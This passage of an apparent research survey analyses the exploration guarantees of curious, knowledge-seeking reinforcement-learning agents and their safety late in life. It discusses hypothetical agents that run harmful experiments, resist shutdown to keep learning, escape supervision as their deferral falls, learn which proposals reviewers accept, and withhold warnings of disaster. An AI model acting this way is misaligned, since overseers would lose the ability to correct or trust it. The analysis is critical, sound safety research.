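A higher threshold reduces exploration but leaves the agent knowing less when it seeks reward. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 bits and the agent gives the true environment a weight of one half. No plan within the horizon has an expected gain above 0.01 bits, so the agent's predictions for any such plan diverge from the truth by at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, which uses divergence to bound differences in probability, the predicted probability of any event is then off by at most 0.083. With an allowance for reward beyond the horizon, the value of the agent's reward-seeking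 plan is within 0.19 of the best possible. This gap closes as the threshold falls, because the weight on the true environment stays above some positive level.

BayesExp is only weakly optimal because it commits to each burst of exploration. It may earn no reward during a burst, even late in its life, so it keeps falling short of the optimal value, though on a shrinking share of steps.

The theorem also excludes agents that grow more patient in proportion to their age. Under the power discounting described earlier, with $\beta = 2$ and a threshold of 0.01, a burst that began at step 1,000 would last 99,000 steps and, by its end, would have taken up 99% of the agent's life. Lattimore proved that no deterministic agent with such horizons can be even weakly optimal. Geometric discounting, which uses a constant factor per step, avoids this problem.

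Leike and Hutter do not expect BayesExp itself to be limit computable, but they built a version that is. It follows an information-seeking policy that is within $\varepsilon_t/2$ of the best. Since a burst begins only when the best policy offers more than $\varepsilon_t$, each burst still has an expected gain of more than $\varepsilon_t/2$, and the bound on the number of bursts only doubles. This tolerance avoids the late-life problem of a fixed one because it shrinks along with the threshold for exploring. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) went beyond asymptotic results. They showed that a careful combination of the two policies achieves the best possible worst-case bounds on how much experience the agent needs, and that it adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case.

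### Inq explores by chance

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* includes a proof that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal. An agent can avoid this limit by randomizing. For example, an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores less and less often but never stops for good.

A timetable of that kind is too crude for general environments, because the agent may miss events that it can observe only at exponentially rare moments. Cohen and colleagues instead tied the probability to what the agent expects to learn. Their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length $m$. An expedition is the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain at the moment it starts. Inq may begin one now or continue one that would have started up to $m-1$ steps ago. It takes the next action of the $m$-step expedition that started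 $k$ steps ago with probability

$$\rho(m,k) = \min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V_{\mathrm{IG}}(m,k)\Big\}.$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{IG}}(m,k)$ is the information the expedition was expected to yield when it started, and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how inquisitive the agent is. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action that maximizes expected reward. The caps keep the total probability of exploring from exceeding one, because each length $m$ has $m$ possible starting times, whose probabilities sum to at most $\frac{1}{m(m+1)}$, and these bounds add up to $\frac12 + \frac16 + \frac1{12} + \dots = 1$ over all lengths.

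Unlike BayesExp, Inq does not commit itself to an expedition. It has to choose to continue at every step, and each time the probability is the same $\rho$, so it completes an $m$-step expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$. The actual expected gain over those $m$ steps is then at least

$$\rho^m \cdot V_{\mathrm{IG}} \ge \frac{\rho^{m+1}}{\eta}.$$

By the earlier argument about overlapping plans, these gains sum to at most $m\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ over the agent's life, and the move to the true environment costs the usual factor of $1/w(\mu)$:

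$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{t} \rho_t(m,0)^{m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

Because the sum is finite, each exploration probability tends to zero with probability one, and Cohen and colleagues show that their total does too. The expected information gain from even the most informative expedition of each length therefore also tends to zero. As with BayesExp, the agent's predictions become accurate for every plan of a fixed length, including plans it never carries out, so it eventually chooses a nearly optimal one. Since exploration then takes up little of any horizon, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to zero, not just the average gap.

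This made Inq the first agent proved to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments. The proof requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent does not grow ever more farsighted. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon could match the result. Inq is not computable for this full set of environments, and no computable agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all of them.

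### How little the bound promises in practice

If $\eta = 1$ and the prior entropy is 100 bits, Inq itself should expect at most a million steps at which its probability of starting a one-step expedition exceeds 1%, because each such step adds more than $0.01^2$ to the sum for $m = 1$. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit on the expected number in that environment rises to about $10^{36}$. A machine that had taken a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have taken less than a billionth of that many steps.

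The bound is weaker for longer expeditions, even before dividing by the prior weight. A six-step expedition has a maximum probability of 1/252 per step, so the guaranteed chance of completing it is at most one in 256 trillion. Even in the agent's own expectation, the bound permits $6 \times 10^{23}$ steps at which the expedition's probability exceeds 0.001. These are upper limits, and an actual agent may do far better, but the theorem can't be used to work out how long to wait.

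Cohen and colleagues therefore also tested Inq in grid-worlds, using the AIXIjs software. They compared it with BayesExp and with the agent that Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) had analyzed in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. That agent picks a candidate environment at random according to its current weights, acts for one effective horizon as if the candidate were true, and then picks again. It never calculates information gain, but it explores because it sometimes acts on a false candidate. If that candidate predicts too much reward, the agent learns from receiving less. Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's gap tends to zero on average over possible lives, which is weaker than convergence with probability one.

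Each grid contained a single dispenser that dispensed reward 75% of the time, and each agent ran 50 times. In 10 by 10 grids, all three agents performed about equally well. In 20 by 20 grids, Inq and BayesExp performed about equally well and both beat Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues think Thompson sampling did worse because the agents could plan only six steps ahead. When it picked a candidate whose dispenser was farther away than that, it moved at random, whereas the other two always had a reason to visit new cells. They note that exploring well in such a grid means visiting new places. The result is therefore no reason to prefer Inq to BayesExp, and the test was unlikely to show the difference between strong and weak optimality.

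### BoMAI hands whole episodes to a mentor

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter used a simpler schedule for their agent BoMAI, which lives in episodes of fixed length. At the start of episode $i$, it calculates how much it would expect to learn if a human mentor chose all the actions in that episode. The gain covers both the environment and the mentor's way of acting. The mentor then takes over the episode with probability

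$$p_i = \min\{1,\; \eta\,\mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

and otherwise BoMAI maximizes its expected reward for the episode.

The proof is Inq's with a single random choice in place of $m$. The expected gain from the episode is at least the probability of exploring times the gain from exploring, which is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\sum_{i} p_i^2\Big] \le \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)},$$

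where $w(\pi^h)$ is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. The exponent is 2 however long the episode is, because BoMAI, like BayesExp, commits itself to the whole of it.

A finite sum of squares does not limit how many episodes the mentor has to supervise. If $p_i = 1/i$, the squares sum to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentored episodes, which is the sum of the $p_i$, grows without bound. It is about 14 in the first million episodes and 28 in the first trillion. If $p_i = i^{-0.6}$, the squares sum to about 5.6, but the expected number is about 630 in the first million episodes and 158,000 in the first trillion.

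The bound does limit the share of mentored episodes. If the expected sum of squares is at most $B$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\Big] \le \sqrt{N B}.$$

With $B = 100$, the mentor should expect to supervise at most 10,000 of the first million episodes, or 1%. But if the environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the mentor's policy has a prior weight of $2^{-50}$, and the prior entropy is 100 bits, then $B$ is about $10^{47}$ for $\eta = 1$, and the limit allows the mentor to supervise every one of the first $10^{47}$ or so episodes.

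Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter interpret their theorem to mean, essentially, that the expected exploration probability falls faster than $1/\sqrt{i}$. This is right if the probability declines steadily, but the probability could also spike. For example, a probability of $1/k$ at episode $2^k$ and zero at all others has a finite sum of squares. At episode $2^{20}$, roughly the millionth, it is 5%, about fifty times $1/\sqrt{i}$. A mentor therefore can't assume that a long period with little exploration will continue.

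### Bonuses that vanish from the task

Practical agents usually add an information bonus to the reward instead of switching between two policies. Caron and colleagues proved that such a bonus fades and concluded that the agent eventually returns to its original task, in the sense that the value of a policy with the bonus converges in probability to its value without it.

The proof assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise with constant variance. The prior must give positive weight to functions near the true one, and the data must be able to distinguish the true function from the alternatives. Under these conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the true function, so it has little left to learn from another observation.

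Caron and colleagues do not need the total information gain to be finite. A coin of unknown bias yields $0.72/n$ bits on its $n$th toss, so the bonuses shrink toward zero but their sum grows without limit. With discounting, the unlimited sum is not a problem, because the value at any time depends mostly on the next few bonuses, which are small late in life.

They also give a rate of decline for a Gaussian-process prior of matching smoothness. If states and actions together have $d$ dimensions and the true function has smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the rate after $n$ observations is

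$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}.$$

When $\alpha = 2$, halving this quantity takes 16 times as much data in four dimensions and 4,096 times as much in twenty. The rate applies to data gathered passively, and an agent that chooses its observations well may do better.

The result compares two values of the same policy, so it shows that the bonus will stop distorting the task, but not that the agent will have found a good policy by then. The theorem also assumes that the agent's beliefs concentrate on the truth, which won't happen for parts of its world that it never visits. Bhavya Sukhija and others applied the same kind of bonus to standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms in MaxInfoRL, a 2024 method. They reported better results than existing methods on hard exploration problems, including control from camera images, but proved a performance guarantee only for the much simpler setting of multi-armed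 bandit problems.

### Curiosity and destruction

Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to find out about everything that might matter, and some of those things may be fatal. In the *Curiosity* paper, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either cause any given event or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible. They had in mind the agent's destruction. They call an agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible, because a real-world agent that can't do anything that might destroy it can do very little. They point out that mental hospitals treat even a pen as a means of self-harm.

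An event is accessible if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes "no heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The agent must be optimal in every computable environment, so it cannot rule any of them out in advance.

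The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent tries a certain plan only $n-1$ times, although it has endless opportunities. A second environment could be identical to the true one except that the $n$th try leads to maximal reward forever. The agent's experience would be the same in both, so it would never make the $n$th try in the second environment either. It would then keep passing up maximal reward there, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do. So the agent must carry out every computable plan infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $N$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows.

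For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, where "regularly" means in situations that make up a positive share of the agent's life. BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson-sampling agent all try everything in the required sense, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that they do so even if a heaven exists.

An agent with a finite amount to learn can still try a dangerous plan infinitely often, because it always gives some positive weight to the possibility that the next try leads to heaven. The total information gained over endless tries can be finite if the gain from each try shrinks fast enough. The theorem gives no timescale. Suppose an agent tries a plan with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each try has a 1% chance of destroying it. It survives its first million steps with a probability of about 87% and its first trillion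 with a probability of about 75%. Its chance of survival falls to 50% only after about $10^{30}$ steps.

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this reasonable, so the "good enough" effect may be an advantage rather than a defect. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he could not settle the question.

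Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Where that is true, as in many games and simulations, the agent can safely try everything. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that exploration methods built on this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world.

### Letting a mentor explore

Their alternative, called Mentee, gives up asymptotic optimality and aims to do at least as well as a mentor. Like BoMAI, it explores by letting the mentor act, but it plans over an endless discounted future instead of one episode at a time. This requires a schedule closer to Inq's. At each step, Mentee defers to the mentor with probability

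$$\sum_{m}\sum_{k<m} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\Big\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{\mathrm{IG}}(m,k)\Big\},$$

where $V_{\mathrm{IG}}(m,k)$ is now the expected gain from $m$ steps of mentoring that started $k$ steps ago.

If Mentee's prior has finite entropy and includes both the true environment and the mentor's true policy, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero. If Mentee also has a bounded horizon, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The mentor need not be an expert. Once Mentee can accurately predict the results of following the mentor's policy, it will follow that policy unless it finds a better one.

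The test used a 10-by-10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chose evenly among some unknown set of directions. There are 15 such sets per cell, so Mentee's uncertainty about the mentor alone was $100 \log_2 15$, or about 391 bits. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. The last three explored until they fell into traps.

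The comparison is biased in Mentee's favor, since its mentor knew where the traps were and its rivals had no such help. But beating the mentor shows that Mentee did more than copy safe behavior, because the mentor ignored the dispensers. A mentor that avoids danger makes only the exploring steps safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it can still generalize badly and enter a trap that the mentor never showed it.

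## What the bound implies for safety over a long life

A knowledge-seeking agent with finite prior entropy can expect only a limited number of large discoveries, which suggests that it might grow safer with age. If it starts with 1,000 bits to learn, it should expect at most 1,000 steps with an expected gain of more than one bit each. Once it has 10 bits left, it should expect at most 10 more such steps. If the agent disturbs the world only when it has something large to learn, the disturbances must also end.

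One can write this hope as an inequality. Let $c_t$ be the harm the agent does at step $t$, in whatever units people choose, and suppose that it never exceeds $k$ units per bit of expected gain. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le k\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t\Big] \le k\,\mathrm{Ent}(w).$$

The first step is an assumption about the world, and the second is the bound on total learning. Nothing in the agent's design makes the assumption true. It fails for preparation, since the agent learns nothing from clearing a forest to build a laboratory until the laboratory opens.

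### One bit can cost nothing or a great deal

Information gain depends only on the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, not on what the agent did to the world to obtain it. Suppose the agent thinks two drugs are equally likely to be the more dangerous one, so learning the answer gains it one bit. It can search old hospital records, which takes two steps, or give the drugs to patients and count the deaths, which takes one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted gain is 0.99 bits from the records and 1 bit from the trial, so the agent runs the trial.

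A knowledge-seeking agent can do great harm for a small gain in information. Suppose the agent can flood valleys to study how rivers carry silt. It learns 1 bit from the first flood, half a bit from the second, a quarter from the third, and so on, for a total of 2 bits. After ten floods, only about 0.002 bits remain. But if the agent has no other source of information, it still prefers an eleventh flood to doing nothing, because any gain is better than none. The bound on total information therefore doesn't limit how many valleys the agent floods.

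The harm per bit may even increase with age, because an agent that discounts the future puts off sources that need long preparation and yield little. Some of these will be slow but harmless, such as waiting for a comet, but others may require the largest construction projects of the agent's life.

### How caution changes with age

Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent avoids actions leading into inescapable traps. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained that an agent that wanted only to predict its future well might jump into a trap on purpose, because its observations there would be the same whatever it did and it would predict them perfectly. A knowledge-seeking agent sees no value in the jump, since it would learn nothing more in the trap.

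A short calculation shows how far this caution goes. Suppose an experiment yields $g$ bits and ends the agent's learning with probability $p$, while $R$ other bits remain to be collected. Without discounting, running the experiment is worth $g + (1-p)R$ and never running it is worth $R$. The agent prefers to run it when

$$g > pR.$$

If the disaster also destroys the result, running the experiment is worth $(1-p)(g+R)$, and the condition becomes $p < g/(g+R)$. The table gives the largest risk the agent would accept for an experiment that yields 1 bit.

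| Other bits remaining | Agent keeps the result | Disaster destroys the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | Any risk, even certainty | 67% |

The risk the agent will accept depends only on the ratio of $g$ to $R$. If experiments shrink in proportion to the remaining information, the agent stays equally cautious. At any age, it will risk up to 1% for an experiment worth a hundredth of everything else. It becomes less cautious when a single experiment makes up a growing share of what is left. With 101 separate questions of equal size, the agent will risk up to 1% to answer one of them. When only one question is left, it will accept any risk to answer it because there is no other information to lose.

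The table compares running the experiment now with never running it. If the experiment will still be available later, the agent does better to collect the other $R$ bits first and take the risk afterward. It then expects $R + g$ bits and loses none of the $R$ bits if the experiment destroys it. A patient knowledge-seeker therefore postpones its most dangerous experiments until late in its life.

Discounting brings them forward. Suppose the agent can run the experiment alongside its ordinary learning, which yields $r$ bits in the current step and less in each later one. Waiting one step reduces the value of the result by $(1-\gamma)g$, but it protects the $r$ bits from a risk of $p$. The agent therefore goes ahead once

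$$r < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{p}.$$

With $g = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent accepts a 10% risk of destruction when its other sources yield less than 0.1 bits per step, and a 50% risk when they yield less than 0.02. If its only other source is a coin of unknown bias, the yield falls below 0.02 bits per toss after a few dozen tosses.

Danger can also attract the agent, because finding out whether something is a trap gives it information about the environment. Suppose a lever either does nothing or destroys the agent, and the agent puts the chance of destruction at 1%. Finding out what the lever does is worth 0.08 bits on average, provided that the agent's last observation shows what happened. An agent with 100 other bits to collect would lose an average of 1 bit of these by pulling the lever, so it doesn't pull it. With fewer than 8 other bits left, the agent expects to learn more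 by pulling the lever than by never pulling it.

A reward-seeking agent, by contrast, becomes less willing to risk its future on exploration as exploration has less to offer. If it expects a reward of 1/2 at every step and has a discount factor of 0.99, its future is worth 50 units of reward at every age. AIXI may therefore eventually decide that exploring is too dangerous, whereas a pure knowledge-seeker has less to lose each time it learns something.

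### Survival and the threat of shutdown

An agent that values its own learning has a reason to resist being switched off. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents whose program the environment can rewrite. A reward-seeker that controls its own inputs can give itself the maximum reward forever, so under reasonable conditions it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. A knowledge-seeker also protects its program, but only to keep learning, and it learns nothing new from survival alone. Ring and Orseau wrote that the threat of death makes the knowledge-seeker "somewhat more timorous", and concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

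The argument about the 2011 agent shows that the agent does what its designers intended, not that its behavior is good for anyone else. But it does point to an advantage late in the agent's life. When nothing remains to be learned, a knowledge-seeker loses nothing by being shut down, while a reward-seeker always has a reason to survive. The advantage is complete only when the remaining information is exactly zero. With a billionth of a bit left, an exact knowledge-seeker still prefers to keep running, unless resisting shutdown has some drawback for it.

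The same calculation applies to punishment. If people will shut the agent down with probability $p$ for running a forbidden experiment, the threat deters it only while $pR$ exceeds $g$. For example, a 5% chance of shutdown deters an agent from running a one-bit experiment if it has 100 bits left to gain, but not if it has 10. The threat of shutdown would therefore work best on a young agent.

This caution does not extend to harm that leaves the agent able to learn. If an explosion would destroy a town but spare the agent's sensors, $p$ is zero and any positive gain is enough to justify the experiment. The agent counts the loss of the town only to the extent that it could still have learned from the town. If the experiment has probability $q$ of destroying a source that would have yielded $r$ bits, the agent subtracts $qr$ from the experiment's value. Whether this protects people depends on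 how large $r$ is.

### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

Elon Musk has based a plan for safe AI on curiosity. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he described its purpose as "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). He argued that a maximally curious AI would favor humanity because a world with people in it is more interesting than one without. He preferred this approach to programming morality into the AI, which would require deciding whose morality to use.

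Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Alexander wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. An AI that found human flourishing interesting might find suffering just as interesting, and keep half of humanity in misery as a control group. It might learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Most important for an aging agent, it would eventually know a great deal about human flourishing and want to learn something else. Scientists have built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they returned to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

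Musk gave a more careful version in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. Patel asked whether people are the most interesting thing the AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free only enough material to add a tiny fraction more robots, all identical to the existing ones, and would destroy the chance to see how humanity develops. He called this a matter of probabilities and thought it better to try than not to.

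This argument from diminishing returns has some force for a knowledge-seeker, which would learn almost nothing from one more copy of a well-studied robot. If the agent has no better use for the space people occupy, it will keep them even for an expected gain of a billionth of a bit of information.

The weak point is the phrase "no better use". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that people would have to be more interesting than every alternative, not just easy ones to beat like rocks and identical robots. If the AI values variety, it can build robots that differ from one another. Mowshowitz also pointed out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity goes nowhere.

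That last objection works against an AI that wants no uncertainty about the future. Alexander gives a similar example of an AI that empties the solar system to be sure of knowing everything in it. A knowledge-seeker in the strict sense would gain nothing this way, for the same reason that it does not jump into traps. It wants to know the rule that governs its environment, including how people would have behaved under conditions that never arose, and killing them leaves those questions unanswered. But the objection about alternatives still applies to a strict knowledge-seeker.

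Musk repeated the claim in an interview with Walter Isaacson that aired in October 2026. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that a curious AI may prefer to see humanity continue and spread to other planets. He also compared people to chimpanzees in a forest, whom humans do not usually try to control. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because chimpanzees have lost much of their forest to people who wanted the land and had no interest in controlling them.

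#### When people are well predicted

Suppose an agent has watched people make some yes-or-no choice 10,000 times under ordinary conditions. As with the coin of unknown bias, another observation is worth about 0.00007 bits. If the agent knows nothing about how people would choose during a famine, the first observation under those conditions is worth 0.28 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, and the agent can get it by causing a famine. If the agent arrives in a peaceful and prosperous world, it learns about that life first, and what it still has to learn about people increasingly concerns situations they have avoided. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* describes the result as an AI that leaves poverty in place to see what people do at the extreme, and stops aging for only some people to study a society with an immortal elite.

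Human creativity can make a knowledge-seeking agent's learning take longer, but it cannot add to the finite entropy of the agent's prior. The best reply is that people never become well predicted, because they keep inventing things and having children, who grow up in circumstances nobody has met before. This describes people well, but part of what they do next may be noise, which has no value to a knowledge-seeker. The rest depends on facts about the environment that the agent can learn only once, and learning them counts toward the same finite total of information.

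The reply is stronger for agents that the bound does not cover. Under the universal prior, there is always an infinite amount left to learn, though not necessarily from people. A real AI also has limited computing power, so it may keep learning from people whose behavior it cannot calculate, much as a limited observer keeps finding patterns in the Game of Life after learning its rule. This seems to be the strongest case for Musk's position. But it still requires people to remain a better subject of study than anything the AI could replace them with, and Musk expects AI to become a million times more intelligent than humans. Such an AI could presumably build things that are harder to predict than people are.

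An entropy-seeking agent would value human unpredictability for its own sake, but it would value a screen of random static more. Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity would be best satisfied by something similarly dull.

Even a lasting interest in people would not amount to concern for them. An agent that wants information about humanity may need only a small population, or detailed records. An ideal Bayesian agent would not run the simulations that Alexander worries about, because it learns nothing from a calculation whose rules it already knows, but a real AI might well run them.

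### What the remedies do late in life

A designer can add something to the agent to make up for what curiosity leaves out. Additions that look similar at the start of the agent's life can differ greatly at the end.

#### A price on side effects

Suppose the agent maximizes its information gain minus $\lambda$ bits for each unit of harm it expects to cause, and that doing nothing counts as harmless. The earlier argument about an agent that pays for each step then applies to harm as well. With $R$ bits remaining, its best plan satisfies

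$$\mathbb{E}[\text{further harm}] \le \frac{R}{\lambda}.$$

With this penalty, the limit on learning also limits harm, and the limit tightens as the agent ages. If the penalty is 0.1 bits per flooded valley, the agent floods four valleys, gaining 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 bits, and leaves the fifth alone because it would yield less than 0.1 bits. An agent with 1,000 bits left to learn may still do up to 10,000 units of harm, so the penalty protects least at the start. In the true environment, the limit is larger by the usual factor of one over the weight the agent gives that environment.

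The penalty for harm covers only the kinds of harm that the designer included, and omissions matter more as the agent ages. As information gains shrink, the agent gradually stops running the experiments that carry a penalty. Harmful experiments with no penalty remain worthwhile however little information they yield, so they make up a growing share of what the agent does.

Several of the safe exploration methods that Cohen, Catt and Hutter review penalize risk or limit how much future reward can vary. These methods would not help here because they protect the agent's own reward, and bystanders benefit only if harm to them also reduces that reward.

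#### A stopping threshold

A rule that stops the agent when little remains to be learned prevents the endless series of ever less useful experiments. With a threshold of 0.2 bits, it would end the floods after four valleys. The rule does not restrain the agent before that point, and an agent that foresees the stop may behave worse as the stop approaches.

Suppose three one-bit questions remain, and the rule stops the agent when it has less than 1.5 bits left to learn. If the agent answers them one at a time, it stops after the second and collects 2 bits. If one much larger experiment would answer all three at once, it collects 3 bits, so the agent prefers the larger experiment. The threshold also weakens the agent's caution early. The agent can't lose information it will never be allowed to collect, so it will accept any risk to itself for its last experiment before the stop, even though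 unanswered questions remain.

#### A second goal

If the agent also values something that does not run out, that goal gradually comes to dominate its decisions, and the agent becomes cautious about its own survival again. Suppose the second goal adds $U$ to the value of the agent's future, converted to bits at the rate at which the agent would trade one goal for the other. The condition for running a risky experiment becomes $g > p(R+U)$. With $g = 1$, $R = 2$ and $U = 100$, the agent accepts a risk of just under 1%, compared with 50% without the second goal. However, the second goal also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown that no longer fades over time.

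Musk has suggested goals of this kind. He told Patel that he would urge Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. In an interview of December 1, 2026, translated in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he proposed that an AI could aim to maximize the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. If total information gain is finite, a goal added to curiosity eventually decides nearly everything the agent does. Curiosity would then contribute almost nothing to people's safety in the long run, and the designer would be back to choosing values for the AI, which Musk had hoped to avoid.

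#### Human approval

People can also require the agent to ask before it experiments. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed a related arrangement for reward-seekers, in which the agent takes an action in a given situation only after a human adviser has taken it there. The proof uses the limit on learning in a way that is relevant to late life. An episode can have zero expected information gain only if the agent expects the same rewards whichever hypothesis is true, and then it no longer matters which hypothesis it acts on. A pure knowledge-seeker has no such reward to protect, but the restriction to approved actions would still apply to it and would not weaken with age.

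Safety depends on how the agent decides when to ask for approval. With mentored exploration, the agent becomes less likely to defer to a human as its expected information gain falls, so a knowledge-seeker would lose supervision just as it became less cautious. A rule that requires approval only for experiments worth more than 0.1 bits has the same fault. It keeps the number of requests finite, but people would review only the first four floods. The rule has to depend on possible harm, but then the requests may never end.

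An agent's proposals probably get harder to review as it ages. Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that if a human can recognize dangerous actions, letting the human veto them is a better solution than their own agent, because vetoes interfere so little. But they doubt that people can always recognize danger. A mentor might never carry out a complicated and unfamiliar plan, yet fail to see that it was dangerous when someone else proposed it. An old agent has already answered the familiar questions, so its remaining proposals are more likely to be complicated and unfamiliar. It may also have learned which proposals its reviewers accept.

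Late in life, an agent that gives the truth enough weight can predict the results of even untried plans, so it could warn the reviewers of most disasters in advance. But an agent that cares only about learning has no reason to warn them if they would then refuse the experiment.
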